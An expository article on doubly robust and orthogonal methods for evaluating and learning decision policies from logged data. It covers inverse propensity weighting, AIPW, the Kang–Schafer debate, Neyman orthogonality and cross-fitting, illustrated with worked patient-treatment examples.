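# Doubly robust and orthogonal methods for evaluating and learning policies from logged data

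## What a log of past decisions can say about a new policy

Doubly robust and orthogonal methods are statistical techniques for evaluating a decision rule that nobody has tried, using records of decisions made under another rule. Doctors at a hospital may have records of who received a drug and who recovered, and want to know how many patients would recover if everyone received it. Engineers at a search engine may have records of advertisements and clicks, and want to know how well a different way of choosing advertisements would have done. The methods combine a model of outcomes with a model of how past decisions were made, in a way that limits the effect of small errors in either one.

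The obvious alternative is to try the new rule on a random share of cases. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) explains that this was often impractical for the Bing search engine's advertising system because an experiment needs a complete implementation of the change, typically runs for a couple of months, and competes with other experiments for limited traffic. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) points out that trials in medicine or education can also be risky or unethical. Using old records takes less time and effort, but they are easy to misinterpret.

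### The log and the value of a policy

Each log entry records the information available about a case ($X$), the action taken ($A$) and the outcome ($Y$). A policy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, based on $X$. The probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ when $X = x$ is written $\pi(a \mid x)$. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the log, and its action probabilities, $e(a \mid x)$, are called propensities. A website can record propensities as it makes decisions, but a researcher working from hospital files has to estimate them. The target policy is the one the analyst wants to evaluate, and off-policy evaluation means estimating its performance from data collected under another policy.

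A log records only what happened after the action taken. A search engine's log shows whether a user clicked the advertisement on the page, but not whether the user would have clicked a different one. Statisticians describe these missing outcomes using potential outcomes, a concept that Wager (2024), in *Causal Inference*, traces to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. Every case has one potential outcome $Y(a)$ for each possible action $a$, which is the outcome that would follow if the case received that action. A patient has a $Y(1)$ with treatment and a $Y(0)$ without it, but only one of the two can ever be observed.

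The policy value is the average outcome if the policy applied to the whole population:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid X)\, Y(a)\Big].$$

Evaluation means estimating the value of one given policy, while learning means picking a good policy from a policy class, the set of policies the decision-maker is prepared to use. In *Efficient Policy Learning*, Athey and Wager (2018) give several reasons for restricting the class, including budgets, fairness, and the need for a decision tree simple enough for emergency staff to follow in the field. Learning relies on evaluation, because the most direct way to learn is to estimate the value of every policy in the class and pick the policy with the highest estimate. The result is usually judged by its regret, which is how far the chosen policy's value falls below that of the best policy in the class.

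Suppose half the patients in a population are mildly ill and half are severely ill. Doctors treated 20% of the mild patients and 80% of the severe ones. With treatment, 90% of mild patients and 50% of severe patients recover. The target policy treats everyone, so its value is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$. For 1,000 patients whose results match these rates exactly, the log contains the following counts.

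| | Patients | Treated | Recovered after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 100 | 90 |
| Severe | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 290 |

Of the 500 treated patients, 290 recovered, a rate of 0.58. This raw average is 12 percentage points too low, because severe patients make up four fifths of the treated group but only half of the population. More data would not correct this, because a raw average from a million patients would still be centered on 0.58 and would only vary less around it.

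Bottou and colleagues describe a real case with the same structure, a 1986 comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%), and a less invasive procedure in 289 of 350 (83%). Yet surgery succeeded more often for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly used the less invasive procedure for small stones, which are easier to treat. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones. Applying each treatment's two success rates to that mix reverses the raw comparison, giving about 83% if everyone had surgery and about 78% if everyone had the other procedure.

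### Three conditions

Correcting for stone size works only if stone size was the only factor that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. In general, an analyst can recover a policy's value from a log if three conditions hold.

The log must record every common cause of the action and the outcome. Among cases with the same $X$, the action must be independent of the potential outcomes. Statisticians call this condition unconfoundedness and write it as $\{Y(a)\} \perp A \mid X$. In the patient example, it holds if severity was the only thing that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' recovery, but it fails if the doctors chose the fittest of the mild patients for treatment and did not record fitness.

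Randomisation guarantees this condition, even when the probabilities differ from group to group. Wager cites an experiment on phone calls to voters in Michigan and Iowa, in which the chance of receiving a call ranged from 1% to 15% depending on the state and on how competitive the congressional district was. The experimenters knew that the condition held because they had randomised the calls themselves. An analyst using ordinary records can only argue that it holds. Wager also cites a study of whether psychiatric hospitalisation prevents suicide, which assumes that the health records of US veterans contain enough medical history to account for who went into hospital. An analyst cannot test this assumption using the log alone, because the test would require outcomes that nobody observed. Separate methods exist for cases where hidden causes are likely.

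The second condition, overlap, requires that every action the target policy may take had a non-negligible chance of occurring in the log. At a minimum, $e(a \mid x) > 0$ wherever $\pi(a \mid x) > 0$. Whether a log meets this condition therefore depends on the target policy. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, their files could still be used to estimate the outcomes of treating everyone, but would contain no evidence about leaving severe patients untreated. A website that always displays the top-scoring advertisement breaks the condition for any policy that would sometimes display a different one. Large-sample theory usually assumes more than a non-zero chance. Strong overlap, as Wager calls it, requires every propensity to lie between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta > 0$. An analyst can at least look for overlap problems by checking how small the known or estimated propensities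 become.

Finally, one case's action must have no effect on another case's outcome. The recorded outcome is then the potential outcome of the action taken, $Y = Y(A)$. Wager considers this assumption reasonable for prescriptions, where one patient's drug seldom affects another patient, and less so in social and economic settings with network effects. It is also harder to defend in advertising, where Bottou and colleagues observe that a stream of irrelevant advertisements can train users to ignore all of them, and that advertisers change their bids in response to how the system treats them. A log collected under one policy may therefore give poor estimates of clicks under another, however carefully the analyst reweights it.

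### One problem, three vocabularies

Econometrics, statistics and reinforcement learning (the branch of computer science concerned with learning which actions earn high rewards) all study this problem. Uehara and colleagues remark that researchers in statistics and reinforcement learning are often unaware of each other's work, and differences in terminology have probably contributed to this. The econometric terms come largely from a line of research that *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) traces to a 2004 paper by Charles Manski, who treated choosing a policy as a problem in statistical decision theory.

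| Object | Econometrics | Statistics | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule under study | treatment rule, assignment rule | treatment regime | target policy |
| Rule behind the log | assignment mechanism | propensity score, treatment mechanism | behaviour policy, logging policy |
| Information about a case | characteristics | covariates, history | context, state |
| Result of an action | outcome, utility | outcome, response | reward |
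| Average result under the rule | welfare | mean response | policy value, expected return |
| Enough chance of each needed action | strict overlap | positivity | coverage, support |

The terms in each row are not perfect synonyms. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that a policy in economics is often a tax schedule or an interest-rate rule, and evaluating it means asking how people respond when the rule changes. The mismatch in causal conditions matters more. Reinforcement-learning researchers generally assume a structure for the decision process and do not use potential outcomes, so unconfoundedness can go unstated. Rawat warns that knowing the exact logging probabilities does not establish it. A hospital may know that exactly 20% of its mild patients received the drug without knowing why those patients did. Known probabilities establish unconfoundedness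 only if the action was actually drawn at random with those probabilities. More exploration, meaning trying a wider range of actions, improves coverage but does not remove any bias from unrecorded causes.

### The direct method and inverse propensity weighting

Under the three conditions, the policy value equals two different expressions that involve only observable quantities. Let $\mu(x,a) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x, A=a]$ be the average outcome among cases of type $x$ that received action $a$. Then

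$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid X)\,\mu(X,a)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(A \mid X)}{e(A \mid X)}\,Y\right].$$

The first equality holds because, without unrecorded common causes, the patients of a given type who received an action are representative of all patients of that type, so their average outcome equals the average of $Y(a)$ for that type. The second equality holds because action $a$ appears in the log with frequency $e(a \mid x)$ among patients of type $x$. Dividing by that frequency and multiplying by $\pi(a \mid x)$ gives the action the share it would have under the target policy. Overlap rules out division by zero.

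Each expression suggests an estimator. The direct method fits an outcome model $\hat\mu$, an estimate of the expected outcome given the case and the action, and averages its predictions over the $n$ logged cases:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid X_i)\,\hat\mu(X_i,a).$$

*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) lists regression adjustment and imputation as other names for the direct method. In the patient example, a model that predicts 0.9 for treated mild patients and 0.5 for treated severe ones gives the correct estimate of 0.70. A model that predicts 0.6 for everyone gives 0.60, and averaging over more patients does not change that estimate.

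The direct method therefore fails through bias, meaning error that does not average out. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) identifies a common source of this bias. Analysts typically fit the outcome model without regard to the target policy, so the model may be accurate where the log is dense and poor where the target policy needs it. Here the treated group contains four severe patients for every mild one, and a model too inflexible to fit both will mostly fit the severe ones. The direct method also produces an estimate when the log has no relevant cases, because a fitted formula can extrapolate. Uehara and colleagues count this as an advantage when the formula is right, since a correct linear model needs less coverage than weighting does. When the formula is wrong, an analyst cannot detect the error from the estimate alone.

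Inverse propensity weighting, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, needs no outcome model. It averages the recorded outcomes after multiplying each by the importance ratio, the target policy's probability of the action divided by the behaviour policy's:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(A_i \mid X_i)}{\hat e(A_i \mid X_i)}\,Y_i.$$

In the example, each treated mild patient gets a weight of $1/0.2 = 5$, each treated severe patient a weight of $1/0.8 = 1.25$, and each untreated patient a weight of zero. The 90 mild recoveries count as 450 and the 200 severe ones as 250, which makes 700 recoveries per 1,000 patients, a recovery rate of 0.70.

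This estimator is unbiased when it uses the true propensities, but wrong ones can cause large errors. For example, an analyst who believed that every patient had a 50% chance of treatment would weight all treated patients by 2 and get 0.58 again. Dudík and colleagues consider this risk smaller in web applications, where the operator usually knows a good deal about how its own system chose actions, but they add that engineering constraints make perfect knowledge rare.

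Variance is a harder weakness to fix. Even with the right propensities, the estimate from 1,000 logged patients has a standard error of about 0.046, compared with 0.014 for treating 1,000 patients and counting recoveries. If the doctors had treated only 2% of the mild patients, ten people with a weight of 50 each would represent all 500, and one recovery more or less would move the estimate by five percentage points. Two common remedies are to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, and to set a floor on the propensities. A floor reduces variance but adds bias. In the original example, a floor of 0.25 cuts the weight of mild patients from 5 to 4, and the estimate drops to 0.61.

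With only two types of patient, an analyst can use the recovery rate among treated patients of each type as the outcome model, or the share of each type who received treatment as the propensity, and the two estimates of the target policy's value will agree exactly. Wager shows the same equivalence for the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. The estimates differ when $X$ contains age, blood pressure and a long medical history, because hardly any two patients are alike and the analyst must rely on a fitted model of recovery or of the doctors' choices. Either model can be wrong without the other being wrong, so the doubly robust estimator uses both. It starts from the outcome model's predictions and applies the weights only to that model's errors.

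## The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator gives every case in the log a score, and the average score is its estimate of the policy value. The score starts with the outcome model's prediction for the case under the target policy. It then adds the residual, which is the recorded outcome minus the model's prediction for the action taken, multiplied by the importance ratio:

$$\hat\Gamma_i = \sum_a \pi(a \mid X_i)\,\hat\mu(X_i,a) + \frac{\pi(A_i \mid X_i)}{\hat e(A_i \mid X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i,A_i)\big), \qquad \hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \hat\Gamma_i.$$

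Inverse propensity weighting uses the importance ratio to make the recorded outcomes representative of the target policy. The doubly robust estimator uses the same ratio to make the model's errors representative of that policy. The average weighted residual then estimates the model's average error under the target policy, and adding it to the model's average prediction corrects for that error.

The score is simpler when the target policy treats everyone. Write $e(x)$ and $\mu(x)$ for the propensity and average outcome of treatment, and let $A_i$ equal 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one. Then

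$$\hat\Gamma_i = \hat\mu(X_i) + \frac{A_i}{\hat e(X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i)\big).$$

An untreated patient's score is just the prediction, since the log has no treated outcome to compare it with. Suppose an analyst knows the propensities in the patient example but has a poor outcome model that predicts 0.6 for everyone. A treated mild patient scores $0.6 + 5 \times 0.4 = 2.6$ if they recovered and $0.6 - 5 \times 0.6 = -2.4$ if they did not. Neither score is a possible probability of recovery, but the scores of all 500 mild patients average 0.90, which is the correct recovery rate. The severe patients' scores average 0.50, also correct, so the overall estimate is 0.70 even though the model predicted 0.60.

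The same score can start from the weighted outcome instead:

$$\hat\Gamma_i = \frac{A_i}{\hat e(X_i)}\,Y_i - \Big(\frac{A_i}{\hat e(X_i)} - 1\Big)\hat\mu(X_i).$$

Inverse propensity weighting averages the first term, and the second term has mean zero when the propensities are correct. Statisticians therefore also call the method augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW.

### Right and wrong models in the patient example

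The wrong outcome model in the table below predicts 0.6 for everyone, and the wrong propensity model gives every patient a 50% chance of treatment.

| Outcome model | Propensity model | Average prediction | Average correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| wrong | right | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.70 |
| right | wrong | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.58 |

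If the outcome model is right, the residuals of treated patients add up to zero within each type, so the weights make no difference. If the outcome model is wrong, they add up to $90 \times 0.4 - 10 \times 0.6 = 30$ for mild patients and $200 \times 0.4 - 200 \times 0.6 = -40$ for severe ones. Multiplying these sums by the correct weights of 5 and 1.25 gives 150 and −50. Their total of 100, divided by 1,000 patients, is the 0.10 missing from the wrong model's estimate. Using a weight of 2 for everyone instead gives 60 and −80, which makes the correction negative when it should be positive.

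In the last row, the doubly robust estimate is further from the truth than the direct method's estimate of 0.60, which uses the same bad outcome model. It is also no better than the raw average.

### Bias as a product of two errors

A short calculation explains all four rows. Treat $\hat e$ and $\hat\mu$ as fixed functions, as they would be if the analyst had fitted them on separate data. Among patients of type $x$, a share $e(x)$ received treatment, and their average residual is $\mu(x) - \hat\mu(x)$. The average score for that type is therefore

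$$\hat\mu(x) + \frac{e(x)}{\hat e(x)}\big(\mu(x) - \hat\mu(x)\big).$$

Subtracting the correct value $\mu(x)$ and averaging over the population gives the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}] - V = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\frac{e(X)}{\hat e(X)} - 1\Big)\big(\mu(X) - \hat\mu(X)\big)\right].$$

The first factor is zero if the propensities are right, and the second is zero if the outcome model is right. With both wrong, mild patients contribute $(0.2/0.5 - 1)(0.9 - 0.6) = -0.18$ and severe patients contribute $(0.8/0.5 - 1)(0.5 - 0.6) = -0.06$. Each type is half the population, so the bias is −0.12, which is the gap between 0.58 and 0.70.

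The formula applies to each patient type separately, so the estimator can be unbiased even when both models are wrong for some types. For example, if the outcome model is wrong only for mild patients and the propensity model is wrong only for severe ones, there is no bias because no type has both errors.

The product also gives the error when both models are slightly wrong. Suppose the true propensity is 10% higher than the estimated one for every patient, and the outcome model predicts 0.05 too little for every patient. The direct method is off by 0.05, and inverse propensity weighting is off by 10% of 0.70, or 0.07. The doubly robust estimate is off by $0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.005$.

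However, the propensity error enters as a ratio. If the estimated propensity is 0.001 and the true propensity is 0.01, the two look close, but the first factor is 9. For such cases, an outcome error of 0.05 becomes a bias of 0.45.

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is consistent if at least one of its two models has a correct form, provided that the three conditions on the log hold. Consistent means that the estimate approaches the true value as the log grows. Double robustness does not limit the error for a log of a given size, or the error when both models have the wrong form.

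### From missing data to logged decisions

Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, trace the idea behind the doubly robust estimator to the survey researchers Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who in 1976 corrected regression predictions with weighted residuals. Survey designers set the sampling probabilities themselves, so they worried only about the regression being wrong and called the method "robust".

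Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994), in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, independently arrived at a more general version. They studied regressions in which some explanatory variables are missing for some subjects, by design or by accident. Their approach adds a term to the weighted equations for the regression coefficients that averages to zero if the probabilities of observing the data are correct. Kang and Schafer credit a 1999 paper by Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins with showing that the best version of this estimator still works when those probabilities are wrong, provided the outcome model is right.

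The same method works for untried policies, because the propensity is the probability of observing a patient's outcome under treatment.

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) applied the estimator to logs of single decisions, a setting computer scientists call contextual bandits. It derived the product formula for bias without assuming that either model was correct.

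For their main experiments, they turned nine public classification datasets into logs. Each label was an action, with a loss of 1 if the label was wrong. For each example they drew one label at random and kept only its loss, so with $k$ labels every propensity was $1/k$. The target policy was a classifier trained on half of the data with all labels visible. Its error rate on the other half gave the true value, which they compared with estimates from 500 random draws of the labels.

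The direct method, using a linear model of the losses, had a bias between 0.063 and 0.281 depending on the dataset, while the bias of inverse propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimator never exceeded 0.007. The doubly robust estimator had a smaller root mean squared error (a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight) than inverse propensity weighting on seven datasets, tied on one, and was marginally worse on another, at 0.016 against 0.015. The improvement was clearest on a letter-recognition dataset, where the error fell from 0.049 to 0.030. On the smallest dataset, with 214 examples, the direct method's error of 0.147 was close to the doubly robust estimator's 0.142 and well below the 0.194 for inverse propensity weighting.

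The differences were larger when Dudík and colleagues used the estimated losses to train new classifiers. Doubly robust losses led to fewer classification errors than weighted ones on all nine datasets, with both learning algorithms they tried. On one set of handwritten digits, one algorithm's error rate fell from 64% to 9%.

Another test used visits to an internet portal by about 3.9 million browser cookies, which averaged 23.8 visits each. The researchers sampled the cookies with unequal probabilities and tried to estimate that average from the sample. The doubly robust estimator's root mean squared error was on average 13.6% lower than that of weighting.

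These results are good evidence for adding an outcome model, even a crude one, to correct weights. They provide little evidence about incorrect weights, because the researchers set the probabilities themselves.

### When both models are slightly wrong

In a 2005 article, Robins and a co-author recommended doubly robust estimators for routine use, arguing that they give the analyst two chances to be nearly right. Kang and Schafer tested the harder case, in which both models are close to the truth but neither is correct.

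They simulated a survey with a 50% response rate. Four independent normal variables determined both a person's outcome and the chance of a response:

$$Y = 210 + 27.4\,z_1 + 13.7\,(z_2 + z_3 + z_4) + \varepsilon.$$

The true mean was 210, but respondents averaged 200 and nonrespondents averaged 220. The analyst saw four transformed variables, such as $\exp(z_1/2)$, instead of the original four. The transformed variables carried the same information, so there was no unmeasured confounding. But the usual linear regression for the outcome and logistic regression for the response both had the wrong form when fitted to these variables.

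An analyst would have had little reason to suspect this. In one sample of 200 people, the outcome regression explained 81% of the variance among respondents, and a plot of its residuals showed no obvious problem. The fitted values from each wrong model correlated at about 0.9 with those from the right one. The table shows the errors when both models were wrong, over 1,000 simulated samples of each size.

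| Method | Root mean squared error, 200 people | Root mean squared error, 1,000 people | Median absolute error, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression alone | 3.26 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 8.35 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Doubly robust (AIPW) | 12.96 | 157.21 | 5.32 |
| Doubly robust (weighted regression) | 3.83 | 3.33 | 2.98 |

The last row is another doubly robust method, which fits the outcome regression with inverse-propensity weights and then averages its predictions. It was far more stable than AIPW, but still worse than the unweighted regression. AIPW had a larger root mean squared error than the raw average of the respondents, which is off by only about 10, and AIPW's error grew with the sample size.

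The estimator was indeed doubly robust. With 1,000 people and only one model wrong, the root mean squared error of AIPW was 1.75 or 1.49, depending on which model was wrong. Kang and Schafer concluded that, in at least some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one."

### The published replies

*Statistical Science* printed four replies alongside the article, all titled *Comment*, which gave largely the same explanation for AIPW's failure. When a propensity is close to zero, a small absolute error in it causes a huge error in the weight. Tan (2007), in *Comment*, observed that outcome regression has to extrapolate in the same region, where the usual model checks cannot detect a mistake. With weighting, the analyst can at least see from the large weights that the estimate is uncertain.

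Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, reran Kang and Schafer's simulation and found samples in which a single case had ruined the estimate. In one sample, a person whose weight should have been about 39 received a weight of about 17,000, and the AIPW estimate was −2,213. Their root mean squared error for AIPW was about 84, compared with Kang and Schafer's 157. Two runs of the same design differ this much because a few extreme samples determine both numbers, so neither is reliable.

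The fairness of the example was more contentious. Robins and colleagues pointed out that they had warned about highly variable weights in earlier papers, and had said in one from 2000 that a method based on an outcome model alone might be preferable when weights vary that much. They attributed the success of plain regression to luck or "cherry-picking." To demonstrate this, they kept the simulated population but hid the respondents' outcomes and revealed everyone else's. With 1,000 people and both models wrong, plain regression now had a mean squared error of 26.6, compared with 8.9 to 11.5 for the five doubly robust estimators they tried.

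In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) denied choosing a convenient example. They had modelled it on a real study of dieting and body mass among adolescents, and had expected the doubly robust methods to perform best. They also objected that the 2005 recommendation had carried no warning about extreme weights. But their explanation for the result supports part of the criticism. The linear regression was badly wrong for many non-respondents and did well only because its overpredictions and underpredictions roughly cancelled out, which an analyst could not count on in another dataset.

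Ridgeway and McCaffrey (2007), in *Comment*, kept the estimator but replaced logistic regression in the propensity model with boosting, which combines many simple step-shaped functions and seldom produces extreme probabilities. AIPW with logistic propensities had 51.3 times the root mean squared error of plain regression, and boosting reduced the ratio to 0.9. When they added an interaction between two variables to the true outcome, the ratio with boosting was 0.6. Kang and Schafer replied that the comparison made only the propensity model more flexible. Adding one product term to the outcome regression, which the data clearly supported, removed nearly all of its bias.

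Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, proposed a hybrid that uses the outcome model alone where the estimated propensity is below a threshold and the doubly robust score elsewhere. Like clipping, this avoids the largest weights, but it depends on the outcome model where data are scarcest.

The exchange does not settle whether regression or doubly robust estimation is better, since a simulation can favour either. The case against using AIPW with a rigid propensity model and very small propensities is much stronger. For such data, Robins and colleagues recommended either not estimating the population mean or reporting how much the estimate changes across many choices of the outcome and propensity models. Flexible models are less likely to have the wrong form, but they need more data to become accurate and can overfit, so they need sample splitting.

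### No protection from hidden causes

Better models of either kind do not help if the log omits a common cause of treatment and recovery. Suppose half of the 500 mild patients were fit and half were frail, and the doctors noticed this but did not record it. They treated 80 fit patients, of whom 76 recovered, and 20 frail patients, of whom 14 recovered. The log still shows 90 recoveries among 100 treated mild patients.

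From this log, an analyst would correctly find that 20% of mild patients were treated and that 90% of those treated recovered. Both models would match the records exactly, and the doubly robust estimate would again be 0.70. But if all mild patients were treated, 95% of the fit half and 70% of the frail half would recover, or 82.5% overall, so the true policy value is about 0.66. The bias formula gives zero here because it compares each model with the averages in the log, and the log's average for treated mild patients differs from the average if all mild patients were treated.

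## Orthogonal scores and cross-fitting

In Kang and Schafer's simulation, the doubly robust estimator failed partly because both regressions had the wrong form. With machine-learning methods, such as neural networks and random forests (averages over many decision trees), the analyst doesn't have to choose a form in advance. But using their predictions directly in the direct method or inverse propensity weighting can give a biased estimate and a confidence interval that misses the true value far too often.

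Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, proposed a remedy for a broad range of estimation problems, and econometricians call it double or debiased machine learning. To estimate a policy value, the analyst computes the doubly robust score for each case with models fitted on other cases. The outcome model and the propensities are nuisance functions, which the analyst estimates only to obtain the policy value.

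### Two sources of bias

A method flexible enough to fit any pattern will also fit noise. Regularisation limits this by pulling predictions towards simpler patterns, for example by penalising large coefficients or keeping trees shallow. For prediction, a little bias is worth accepting for a large cut in variance. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning via Neural Nets for Generalized Linear Regression*, explain why this trade is bad for estimating an average effect. Averaging often makes the variance much smaller but leaves a similar bias, so the bias dominates.

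In the patient example, the correct predictions after treatment are 0.9 for mild patients and 0.5 for severe ones. Suppose regularisation pulls both a fifth of the way towards 0.58, the average among treated patients. The predictions become 0.836 and 0.516, and the direct method gives 0.676 instead of 0.70. With 10,000 patients, the doubly robust estimate would have a standard error of about 0.0065, so the direct method's error of 0.024 is more than three times that standard error.

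*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this regularisation bias from overfitting bias, which arises when the analyst fits the models and computes the estimate on the same cases. Suppose the log contains such detailed medical histories that no two patients are alike. An extremely overfitted model might reproduce the recorded outcome of every treated patient in its training data and predict 0.6 for everyone else. Every residual is then zero, so the doubly robust correction is also zero, even with perfect propensities. The predictions add up to 290 for the treated patients and 300 for the untreated ones, so the estimate for all 1,000 patients is 0.59. If the analyst had fitted the same model on different patients, it would have predicted 0.6 for all 1,000. The residuals would then have reflected its errors, and the correction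 would have brought the estimate to 0.70.

Even slight overfitting can bias an estimate. In *Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed predictions that lay a fraction $N^{-1/2+\epsilon}$ of the way from the correct value to each recorded outcome, where $N$ is the sample size and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. These predictions approached the truth almost as fast as a simple average would, but without sample splitting, the bias of the regression estimate grew relative to its sampling error, in proportion to $N^{\epsilon}$.

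### A zero derivative

The first part of the remedy is a score whose average barely changes when the nuisance functions are slightly wrong. Let $\eta_0$ stand for the true nuisance functions and $\eta$ for any other candidates. A score $\psi$ is Neyman orthogonal if

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(\eta_0+\lambda(\eta-\eta_0))\big]\Big|_{\lambda=0}=0 \quad\text{for every candidate } \eta.$$

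Here $\lambda$ measures how far the functions have moved from the truth ($\lambda=0$) towards the candidates ($\lambda=1$). The condition requires the expected score to have zero derivative at the truth in every direction. The name refers to Jerzy Neyman, who used such scores for hypothesis tests in 1959.

To check the three estimators, write $w(x,a)=\pi(a\mid x)/e(a\mid x)$ for the true importance ratio, and let $\Delta w$ and $\Delta\mu$ be the candidates' errors in the ratio and in the outcome model. The expected score of the direct method is

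$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid X)\big(\mu+\lambda\Delta\mu\big)(X,a)\Big] = V+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,\Delta\mu(X,a)\Big].$$

Its derivative is the outcome model's average error under the target policy, which is generally not zero. For inverse propensity weighting,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w+\lambda\Delta w)\,Y\big]=V+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta w(X,A)\,\mu(X,A)\big],$$

so any error in the weights that is correlated with the outcomes, or that does not average to zero, also has a first-order effect.

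The doubly robust score has four terms containing $\lambda$:

$$V+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a\pi\,\Delta\mu\Big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta\mu]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta w\,(Y-\mu)]-\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta w\,\Delta\mu].$$

The first two terms cancel because weighting logged cases by $w$ gives the average under the target policy. The third term is zero because the true residual $Y-\mu$ averages to zero for every type of case and action. That leaves $V-\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta w\,\Delta\mu]$, whose derivative at $\lambda=0$ is zero.

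The table applies these formulas to the two wrong models from the patient example. One predicts 0.6 for everyone, and the other gives every treated patient a weight of 2. At $\lambda=0.1$, each function is one tenth of the way from the truth to its wrong model.

| $\lambda$ | Bias of direct method | Bias of weighting | Bias of doubly robust estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
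| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.012 | −0.0012 |

Orthogonality gives no advantage when the errors are large. As the models improve, however, the doubly robust bias falls in proportion to $\lambda^2$, while the other two biases fall in proportion to $\lambda$.

### Orthogonality and double robustness

Double robustness allows one function to be wrong by any amount as long as the other is exactly right, whereas orthogonality concerns small errors in all the functions at once. Chernozhukov, Escanciano and colleagues (2016) show in *Locally Robust Semiparametric Estimation* that the zero derivative that defines orthogonality is necessary for double robustness but does not guarantee it.

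A regression problem illustrates the gap. In the partially linear model, the outcome is $\theta$ times the treatment plus an unknown function of the case's characteristics. An analyst can estimate $\theta$ by predicting both the outcome and the treatment from the characteristics, then regressing the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. If the two predictions have errors $\Delta\ell$ and $\Delta m$, the expected score is off by

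$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\ell\,\Delta m]-\theta\,\mathbb{E}[(\Delta m)^2].$$

Both terms are products of two errors, so the score is orthogonal. It is not doubly robust, because the second term is the square of the treatment error and remains even when the outcome is predicted perfectly.

With machine learning, the analyst can expect both functions to be somewhat wrong, so a guarantee that requires one of them to be exactly correct matters less. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2021) say in *RieszNet and ForestRiesz* that their results rely on the bias being a product of two errors, not on double robustness.

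*Locally Robust Semiparametric Estimation* also gives a general recipe for building an orthogonal score. The analyst starts with any formula that identifies the quantity of interest and adds a term that cancels the first-order effect of estimating the functions in that formula. For the direct method, this term is the weighted residual, which gives the doubly robust score. Ahrens and colleagues show that starting from inverse propensity weighting gives the same score.

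### Cross-fitting

An orthogonal score does not prevent overfitting bias, as happened with the model that reproduced its training data. The simplest solution is to fit the models on one half of the log and average the scores over the other half, but this wastes data. Cross-fitting repeats this with the halves swapped, so that every case contributes a score. The following steps adapt an algorithm for average treatment effects from *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) to policy values.

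1. Divide the $n$ logged cases at random into $K$ groups of equal size, called folds.
2. For each fold, fit the outcome model and the propensity model using only the cases in the other folds.
3. Use these models to compute the doubly robust score $\hat\Gamma_i$ of each case in the fold that was left out.
4. Average all $n$ scores to get the estimate $\hat V$.
5. Divide the standard deviation of the scores by $\sqrt n$ to get the standard error, and take $\hat V \pm 1.96$ standard errors as a 95% confidence interval.
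6. Repeat the procedure with new random folds and report the median estimate, with a standard error that also reflects the spread between repetitions.

Within a fold, the fitted models are fixed functions that do not depend on the cases being scored, so the product formula for the bias applies exactly. The remaining effect of the models' errors is random noise with mean zero, which becomes negligible relative to the sampling error as the models improve. The standard error in step 5 therefore needs no adjustment for the estimation of the nuisance functions.

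A simulation by Ahrens and colleagues isolates the effect of cross-fitting, because every estimator in it uses an orthogonal score. They estimated a treatment effect using 200 instruments, variables that influence the outcome only through the treatment. Only six of them influenced the treatment, and the true effect was zero. With 1,000 observations and boosted trees for the treatment model, the average bias without cross-fitting was 0.37, and none of the 95% intervals from 1,000 simulated samples contained the true effect. Five-fold cross-fitting reduced the bias to −0.02, and 95.9% of the intervals contained the true effect.

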